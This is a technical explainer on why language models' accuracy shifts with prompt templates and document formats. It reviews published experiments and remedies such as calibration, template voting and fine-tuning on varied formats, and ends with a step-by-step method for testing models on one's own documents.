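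The published evidence for this is limited. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites earlier work in which a pattern's frequency in the training data predicted performance on rare patterns better than its difficulty did. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) counted phrases associated with different prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or for equations first, in about 81.7 trillion tokens of training text. It describes the link between frequency and performance as a correlation. Neither result is about separators, JSON or Markdown.

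A direct test would be to count how often each format appears in an open model's training data and compare those counts with the model's accuracy in each format. A better test would be to train copies of the same model on the same content in different formats.

The best evidence that training data matters is still an experiment by Tao and colleagues, in which further training on noisy text made language models less sensitive to that noise. It shows causation more clearly than any comparison of already trained models, but it tested character noise, not templates.

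### Why released models can't isolate a cause

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that several intertwined factors determine a model's sensitivity, but the four they name can't explain all the differences in their own scores. Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct come from the same company, have about the same number of parameters, and are both dense and instruction-tuned. Yet the older model scored 1.37 and the newer one 1.57, a difference of 0.20, which is more than twice the average effect of tuning.

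Alibaba changed both the training text and the tuning between those two releases, so we can't tell from the scores which change was responsible. The same problem applies to the two Llama 70B models in the study by Romanou and colleagues, although there the newer model was steadier. Even within one series, the largest model may have received different tuning from the smallest.

Closed models are harder still to compare. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their leading models' parameter counts or describe the training data in any detail. If GPT-5.2 handles a damaged document better than GPT-4o, an outsider can't tell whether the cause is size, architecture, pretraining or tuning.

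To isolate a cause, researchers have to train the models themselves and change one thing at a time, as the 2025 study did with the tuning loss and *TokSuite* did with the tokenizer. *TokSuite* also found that larger models lost less accuracy to noise than smaller ones with the same tokenizer, which is some of the cleaner evidence on size. Such experiments are affordable only at small sizes, so researchers have to guess whether the results hold for a frontier model.

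## What makes a model steadier in practice?

The most practical remedy for a closed model is to ask the same question in several formats and choose the most common answer. Training on varied formats also helps, at least in small models, though mostly with formats like those used in training. These remedies also test the proposed causes, because each one changes something within a single model.

### Correcting a lean toward one answer

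Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on eight small open models and 52 tasks. The one that worked most often was batch calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. For each possible answer y to a question x, it subtracts the average log-probability that the model gave y over a batch of B questions:

```
score(y) = log P(y | x) − (1/B) · Σ log P(y | xᵢ)
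```

Suppose a template biases a model toward labeling film reviews positive, and the model gives four reviews probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being positive. Without calibration, the cutoff is 0.5 and the model labels all four positive. Calibration raises the cutoff to about 0.77, so the last two become negative. This corrects two errors if those two reviews are negative, but adds two errors if all four are positive.

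Calibration reduced the spread between formats for six of the eight models, but it was very unreliable when one class made up 90 percent of the examples. As the film reviews show, the method treats any strong overall preference as a bias, even when most of the answers really are the same. This makes it a poor choice for tasks like finding a rare clause in a pile of contracts.

Calibration's success on balanced tasks suggests that many templates shift the probability a model assigns to a label on all questions at once, without affecting its underlying ability to do the task. The 4.3% accuracy that Sclar and colleagues found on the stereotype task looks like an extreme case of this shift. Calibration can't fix a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

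Sensitivity-aware decoding takes a different approach and penalizes answers whose probability is unstable. The version that Seleznyov and colleagues tested replaces 15 percent of the input's tokens with random ones, does this five times, and measures the variance s of each answer's probability:

```
score(y) = 0.7 · P(y | x) − 0.3 · s(y)
```

The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the penalty can only change the answer when the two best options are within about 0.1 of each other. Random tokens are also an indirect way to measure how an answer depends on colons and capitals.

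### Voting over several formats

Template ensembles run each question in five formats, average each answer's probability across them, and pick the answer with the highest average. This reduced the spread for four of the eight models. Like the other two methods, it requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, so Seleznyov and colleagues used a majority vote over the written answers for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.

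Here is an invented example with four questions and five formats:

| Question | Right answer | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Format 5 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | C | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | D | A | A | D | A |
| 4 | C | D | D | C | D | D | D |
| **Accuracy** | | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The vote corrects the scattered mistakes on questions 2 and 3. On question 4, it throws away the only correct answer.

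On ten tasks, voting lowered GPT-4.1's mean spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model. If GPT-4.1 had an independent 62.4% chance of being right in each format, a vote across five formats would have raised its accuracy to about 72%, so most of its mistakes must recur from format to format.

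Voting across five versions takes five model calls per question, which is cheap for a short question but expensive when each call includes a long contract. If the answers are free text, a person or program also has to decide which ones agree. Voting can't restore information that a converter has dropped from all five versions.

### Fine-tuning on varied formats

If models are sensitive because they have seen too few formats, training on more formats should help. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They used up to 1,000 examples per task, repeated in different formats, and excluded the test questions.

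This raised accuracy, but the spread shrank for only one of the eight models, with no clear change for six and an increase for the other. The models probably became better at the tasks themselves, since the training examples came from the same tasks as the test. Adding a consistency loss, which penalizes a model for giving different output probabilities in two formats, gave all eight models lower accuracy and a larger spread than plain fine-tuning did.

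These models were already instruction-tuned, so they had probably seen many formats before the experiment. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) instead trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. Each dataset came with several human-written templates, which differed in wording and option order as well as layout.

Their strategies differ in how they fill each batch, the group of examples that the model processes before its parameters change. The table shows the average score over templates, with the score on the worst template in parentheses. The scores are Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the reply in the same order, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

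| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 51.4 (30.8) | 47.9 (21.0) | 63.4 (41.6) | 63.9 (51.9) |
| All templates, shuffled | 55.4 (40.6) | 53.1 (31.0) | 66.8 (48.5) | 64.2 (45.8) |
| All templates, one per batch | 56.3 (44.9) | 53.4 (36.3) | 65.3 (46.2) | 64.5 (49.3) |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 55.6 (45.2) | 52.4 (37.9) | 65.5 (46.7) | 64.8 (46.4) |
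| Consistency loss (PPCL) | 52.1 (36.8) | 53.1 (31.6) | 65.9 (48.0) | 64.9 (47.0) |
| Contrastive loss (CoIN) | 52.9 (39.2) | 51.1 (30.2) | 67.3 (48.0) | 64.3 (53.0) |

The contrastive loss pulls together the model's internal vectors for different versions of the same example and pushes apart those for different examples.

Varied templates clearly helped the two small models. More training alone can't explain this, because five passes through the single-template data raised the worst scores only to 35.4 and 24.2. However, most of the methods with several templates lowered Llama-3.1-8B's worst score.

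A large gap between the best and worst templates remained, which Sadrieh and Štefánik put at 40 to 57 percent of performance. Averaging their scores over the four models gives a gap of about 56 percent for single-template training and 40 to 47 percent for the other methods, so the top of their range seems to describe the baseline. Part of the gap may also be due to chance, because one of the test datasets has 15 templates but only 56 questions.

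### Do templates pull a model in opposite directions?

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend either putting one template in each batch or shuffling them all. They say that using one per batch helps by avoiding conflicting gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's errors. Suppose the same example in three templates would change a parameter by +3, +2 and −4. If all three are in one batch, the average change is only +0.33.

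At least two templates produced gradients with opposite signs for 57 percent of the trained parameters in Llama-3.2-1B and 64 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging gradients across templates reduced their size by 18 to 20 percent. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which fits the idea that those layers deal most with the surface of the text.

These figures are less worrying than they seem. If the gradient directions for five templates were random, about 94 percent of parameters would have a conflict, so their gradients agree far more than they would by chance. Different questions in the same template also produce conflicting gradients, which ordinary training routinely averages.

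The scores give the explanation little support either. Using one template per batch gave slightly higher averages than putting all templates of an example in one batch for the small models, and slightly lower averages for the large models. Its score on the worst template was lower on three of the four models. It beat shuffling on both small models. But in Sadrieh's master's thesis, which used a somewhat smaller set of training templates, shuffling gave the highest average of these strategies on three of the four models. The variety of templates seems to matter more than how they are arranged in batches.

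The thesis also tests the explanation more directly by removing the conflicts. Its main method, Prompt-TIES, calculates a separate gradient for each template and drops the smallest 20 percent of the values. For each parameter, it adds up the positive and negative changes separately, keeps the side with the larger total, and averages only those values. In the example above, the positive changes total 5 and the negative one is 4, so the parameter changes by +2.5 instead of +0.33. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops 20 percent of the values at random, scales up the rest, and then combines them in the same way.

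Sadrieh measured how much the score on each question varied between templates, counting only questions that the model could solve in at least one of them:

| Model | Shuffled: average score | Shuffled: variance | Prompt-TIES: average score | Prompt-TIES: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8 | 0.124 | 54.1 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.2 | 0.114 | 50.0 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.9 | 0.033 | 55.0 | 0.034 |
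| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 0.031 | 64.3 | 0.026 |

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance in the small models, though their scores on the worst template hardly changed. It barely reduced the variance in the large models. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA explains the difference, since only the large models used it, but size could matter too.

The halving of variance also depends on the scoring method. When Sadrieh ranked the answer options by probability instead of comparing the written replies, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by only 8 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and 2 percent in Qwen3-0.6B. The variance may also fall when a model gets worse, because a question that goes from right in some templates to wrong in all of them drops out of the calculation. Sadrieh checked six difficult examples by hand. The model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer in every template on four of them, and one of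 those four answers was wrong.

### Does exposure to varied formats cause steadiness?

The comparison with extra single-template training is good evidence that template variety itself made the small models steadier, but the benefit carries over only partly to new tasks. In the thesis, shuffled templates raised the worst-template score by 19 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 16 for Qwen3-0.6B on new examples from the training tasks, in the same templates. On new tasks with new templates, the gains were 4 and 6 points. The two tests contain different tasks, so their gains are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large.

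Training on more templates generally helped, with smaller gains as the number grew, although Llama-3.2-1B did worse with three than with two. Picking a good template was no substitute for training on several. Qwen3-0.6B scored higher after training on the templates that had looked worst in an earlier run than after training on those that had looked best.

In a larger example from NVIDIA, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that the accuracy of early Nemotron models moved by up to 15 points when only the phrasing of the prompt changed. The developers took 50 combinations of an instruction and an answer format and had a language model write versions that differed in tone, strictness, length and order. They then used a training mixture of 75 percent varied prompts and 25 percent standard ones. In Nemotron 3 Nano, accuracy varied roughly half as much between prompts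 on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

Greco and colleagues don't describe an otherwise identical model trained without the varied prompts, so other changes in training may explain part of the result. The model may also have become better at answering in the requested format, which would leave fewer replies that a scoring program can't read. Still, the result agrees with the small experiments and with Tao and colleagues' training on noisy text.

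The failures of the two added losses are informative. PPCL made Llama's output probabilities more alike across templates on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN brought the internal vectors closer together only at the end of the answer, where its loss applied, and had little or no effect at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering.

Sadrieh then moved CoIN's loss to the end of the prompt in the two small models. The vectors there separated much more clearly by meaning, but the answers didn't become steadier, and Qwen3-0.6B's average score fell by 4.4 points. This counts against the theory that models are sensitive because they place equivalent prompts far apart internally. The distance may instead be a side effect.

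### How to choose a model for your own documents

Because sensitivity depends so much on the task and the type of change, a published score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular set of documents. A small test is more useful:

1. Collect about 200 questions with known answers from your own documents. Include some whose correct answer is "not in the document" and some that depend on tables, crossed-out text or other marks.
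2. Prepare each document in the forms the model will actually receive, such as the original text, the output of your converter and a Markdown version. Check that a person can still answer the questions from each form. If not, replace the converter before blaming the model.
3. Write two or three ordinary prompt templates, and use the same ones for every model.
4. Run every combination at least three times without changing anything, at the reasoning setting you plan to use. If rerunning a prompt changes 6 percent of the answers and a new format changes 7 percent, the format hardly matters.
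5. Record separately whether your software could read each reply and whether the answer was right. Check some of the replies by hand.

With 200 questions, three document forms, two templates and three runs, the test takes 3,600 calls per model. The last step matters because a better output instruction may fix a reply that a program can't read, but it won't fix a model's misreading of a contract. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of 140,000 replies from four instruction-tuned models, found that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer.

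Comparing two formats question by question helps show whether a difference between them could be chance. If a model answers 14 questions correctly only in the first format and 6 only in the second, the first leads by 4 percentage points on a 200-question test. But 20 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 12 percent of the time, so it would take more questions to establish that the lead is real.

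The next step is to weight the results by how often each form occurs. Suppose model X scores 90% on clean text and 78% on scans, while model Y scores 82% and 80%. Y is steadier, but X gets more answers right unless scans make up more than 80% of the documents. Y may still be the better choice if a mistake on a scan does much more harm than one on clean text.

The same test should include possible remedies. Worked examples are easy to add and can help a capable model. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiment, four examples raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score on the worst template from 19.1 to 46.9, close to the best result from training, but they barely helped Llama-3.2-1B. Correcting OCR text first and telling the model what format to expect are also worth trying, though neither reliably makes up for a bad conversion.

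The test is worth repeating whenever the model or the converter changes, because a prompt tuned for one model may be a poor choice for its successor.
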